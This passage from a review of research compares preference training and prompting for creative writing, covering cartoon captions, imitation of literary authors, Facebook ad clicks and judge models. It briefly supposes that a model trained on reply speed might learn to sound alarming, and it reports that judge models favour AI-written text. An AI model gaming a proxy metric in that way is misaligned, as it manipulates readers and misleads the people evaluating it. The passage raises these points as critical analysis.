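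The choices of both the crowd workers and the editor suggest that Claude's captions were no better than those ranked about 1,000th. The crowd workers preferred the top ten captions to the 1,000th-ranked ones about 58% of the time and to Claude's about 65% of the time. The editor did so 94% and 98% of the time, respectively. GPT-4 Turbo, however, chose Claude's captions over the 1,000th-ranked ones in 82% of comparisons. The human evidence is indirect and comes from few judges, but they and GPT-4 Turbo disagreed by a wide margin.

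The editor complained that AI "tends to be too verbose in almost any task", and said that the human captions were better phrased, regardless of how funny they were. He may also have recognised some famous winners among them. The crowd workers' 35% is harder to interpret, because their choices were close to random even on an easier comparison. Inattentive judging pulls every win rate towards 50%, so the figure may overstate how often attentive readers would find Claude funnier.

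These results cast doubt on the win rates for DPO and GPT-4o as well. If judge models overrate text by other models, the true win rates of both against people are lower than the measured ones. The comparison between the two could also be unfair, because GPT-4o judged its own best captions.

### Why DPO made the captions more varied

DPO raised the diversity of meaning among the ten captions from 0.535 to 0.708, close to the contestants' level of about 0.75. GPT-4o reached only 0.579, even though its prompt asked for all ten captions at once, which usually makes a model's answers more varied.

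Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training pairs explain this result. Each cartoon came with many chosen captions by different people, so the model could not learn to favour a single joke. When Lanchantin and colleagues had a model write its own pairs, DPO reduced variety instead. But the SFT stage also used varied human captions and reached only 0.581, so varied data may not fully explain the result. DPO started from the SFT model, and nobody has separated the effects of the two stages.

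The added variety may partly explain DPO's better results. DPO and RLHF did about equally well when GPT-4 Turbo compared whole groups of captions, but DPO was far ahead when only the best caption in each group counted. Ten different jokes are more likely to include a good one than ten versions of the same joke. Sam would benefit too if he asked for ten drafts and used the best one, but not if software sent the first draft automatically.

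### Five examples in the prompt

In a smaller study of the same kind of cartoon, Cao and Young (2024, *Predicting Winning Captions for Weekly New Yorker Comics*) had eight systems caption about 130 cartoons and picked the best caption for each. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the best caption 37% of the time with a few-shot prompt containing five cartoons and their winning captions. It did so 19% of the time with a chain-of-thought prompt, which told it to describe the scene, list the odd details and revise several ideas.

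The study did not test GPT-4V with neither examples nor long instructions, so the examples may have helped or the long instructions may have hurt. Examples did not help LLaVA-NeXT, a much smaller open model. Its captions were chosen as best for 9% of cartoons without examples, 1% with five examples and 5% after fine-tuning. Cao and Young chose the best captions themselves, and their criteria could favour captions on the same theme as the official winner.

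Newer models also did better with examples than with step-by-step reasoning. Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Wings of Imagination*, used GPT-5 to compare the models' captions with the top ten human captions. GPT-4o's captions won 58% of comparisons with a few-shot prompt and 46% with chain of thought, and Claude 4's won 62% and 37%. These win rates are weak evidence that prompted models now beat the best contestants, because judge models may overrate text by other models. GPT-5 agreed with the voters on 73.5% of pairs of human-written captions, slightly less often than GPT-4 Turbo had on groups of ten.

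### Imitating published authors

The strongest evidence from readers that training can succeed where prompting fails comes from a study of literary prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked models and 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words.

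In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt as the writers, which contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of what to write. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, and trained each copy to produce the passages from their descriptions. This was SFT, with no rejected texts, so the study doesn't test DPO.

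The 28 writers judged pairs of excerpts without knowing who or what had written them, and never judged their own. So did 516 college-educated general readers. For questions of style, they also saw the original author's passage. The results cover 10,920 judgements, which the researchers report as odds ratios. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the model's excerpt with probability $p$, the ratio is

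$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means a win rate of about 74%, not the 89% that odds of 8.16 to 1 would imply. The table lists each odds ratio with the model's win rate.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| MFA writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
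| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both questions. The general readers had not disliked the prompted text, and they already preferred it to the human writing on quality.

The researchers trace much of the experts' dislike to recognisable habits of AI writing. The detection program Pangram identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted excerpts, the experts were less likely to choose those Pangram rated as more machine-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers showed no such tendency. These results fit the evidence that a few examples in a prompt often fail to override the style that instruction tuning gives a model. Training on an author's own prose seems to have removed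 much of that style.

Fine-tuning used far more data than prompting, with whole books in training and only 20 excerpts in the prompt. Authors with more text did not get better imitations, so a smaller collection might be enough, but the study didn't test one as small as Sam's. The prompted and fine-tuned results also cover different sets of authors, and the prompted results average three models while the fine-tuned ones come only from GPT-4o. Each fine-tuned model contributed one excerpt, which many people read, so the thousands of judgements cover only 30 fine-tuned excerpts. Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author.

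*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), reports that the experts preferred human writing to prompted text 82.7% of the time, compared with the 73% implied by the odds ratio. Counting each pair once, by the majority vote of three readers, would be expected to raise the figure by about this much. In interviews afterwards, the expert writers said preferring AI text had shaken their confidence in their own taste.

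### Clicks on advertisements

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to rewrite advertisers' text so that more people would click on it. Unlike readers in a study, people scrolling through Facebook do not know they are judging the text, so their clicks offer a different kind of evidence.

Jiang and colleagues took their preference pairs from old advertisements that had run with several versions of the text but the same image and audience. The version with the higher click rate was the chosen response. They could have used DPO on these pairs directly, but instead they trained a reward model on them and then used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, with a penalty for length. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that had already undergone SFT on rewritten advertisements.

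For ten weeks in early 2024, Facebook randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either the new model or the SFT model. Advertisers with the new model had a click rate of roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%, a relative increase of 6.7%. The 95% interval for that increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the effect could be very small. Those advertisers also created 18.5% more versions of their text, which suggests they found more of the suggestions worth using.

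The experiment is good evidence that preference training can change what people do outside a laboratory. It doesn't show that training works better than prompting, because no group of advertisers received a prompted model. The SFT model was also a modest baseline, since it had learned to follow instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten" without any information about clicks. The result reflects the advertisers' decisions as well as the model's writing, because they could edit or ignore every suggestion.

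Clicks are easy to collect, and readers are unlikely to click just to be polite, but clicks measure whether a text gets attention, not whether readers think it is well written. For example, a model trained on which emails got the fastest replies might learn to sound alarming. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to use purchases, but these were too rare to give a clear signal. They also warn that training for clicks may conflict with creativity, an advertiser's preferred tone and the variety of advertisements on the site.

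### Experts and crowds

Experts and voters can disagree about the same human-written captions. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026), an expert captionist matched all of the editors' choices among finalists, but agreed with voters on 60% of pairs that set a top-ten caption against one ranked about 1,000th, and on 40% of pairs that set a caption ranked about 30th against one ranked about 300th. The paper attributes this to the fact that experts value originality and craft, while voters prefer jokes that more people will understand.

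The former editor in the study by Zhang and colleagues agreed with the voters far more often, in 94% of comparisons. He was comparing groups of ten captions, which averages out much of the random variation between single captions. If an expert agrees with the voters on 60% of single pairs, and the captions' appeal to that expert varies randomly around each group's average, comparing groups of ten would raise agreement to about 79%. The two experts' different tastes may explain the rest of the gap.

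General readers also disagree with one another. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. On the quality of prompted excerpts, agreement was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. An average preference of 57% among general readers could therefore reflect many people with strong but opposite tastes, or many with only weak preferences.

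A much larger group of readers gave similar results with more recent prompted text. In a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, cited in a revision of Chakrabarty and colleagues' paper, more than 86,000 readers compared human passages with AI versions and chose the AI text 54% of the time. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude selected the human passages, not all of them especially good, before writing its own versions. FlowingData's *ai or human writing passages* (2026) adds that such short extracts don't test whether a writer can stay coherent for long. The readers also chose to take the quiz, so they may not represent the newspaper's audience.

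### Tastes that are hard to put into rules

The kind of judge also affects how much of a preference can be captured in written rules, and therefore in a compiled specification. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 317 million real judgements of 2.8 million texts, including votes on stories and jokes, editors' selections and academic prizes. They compared two ways of predicting which texts people had favoured. In the first, language models proposed written criteria, a judge model scored the texts on them, and a trained model combined the scores. The second trained Llama-3.1-8B directly on the texts and the recorded judgements, with the criteria scores as extra information.

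They measured accuracy by the chance of ranking a favoured text above an unfavoured one, where guessing gives 0.5. For votes on Reddit stories, the written criteria reached 0.665 and the fully trained model 0.792. The criteria therefore captured this share of the predictable preference:

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} \approx 57\%$$

Adding more criteria would not have helped much. Eight criteria reached 0.607, or 37% of the predictable preference, and the estimated limit for any number of criteria was 0.668. Some of the remaining gap with the trained model may come from features unrelated to quality, since correcting for more of these features lowered that model's score towards 0.73.

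The gap disappeared for stories that editors had chosen for best-of lists. Across the fields studied, expert selections were generally the easiest to express as criteria and popular votes the hardest. Jokes were an exception, since criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in Reddit votes. If the same pattern holds for writing, a specification should work better for an editor's standards than for a large audience's taste.

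Spangher and colleagues tested how well models predict judgements, not how well they write, but a wrong prediction can lead to a wrong choice between drafts. When the two approaches picked different stories as the best response to the same prompt, the trained model's pick was the readers' favourite about one and a half times as often as the pick based on the criteria.
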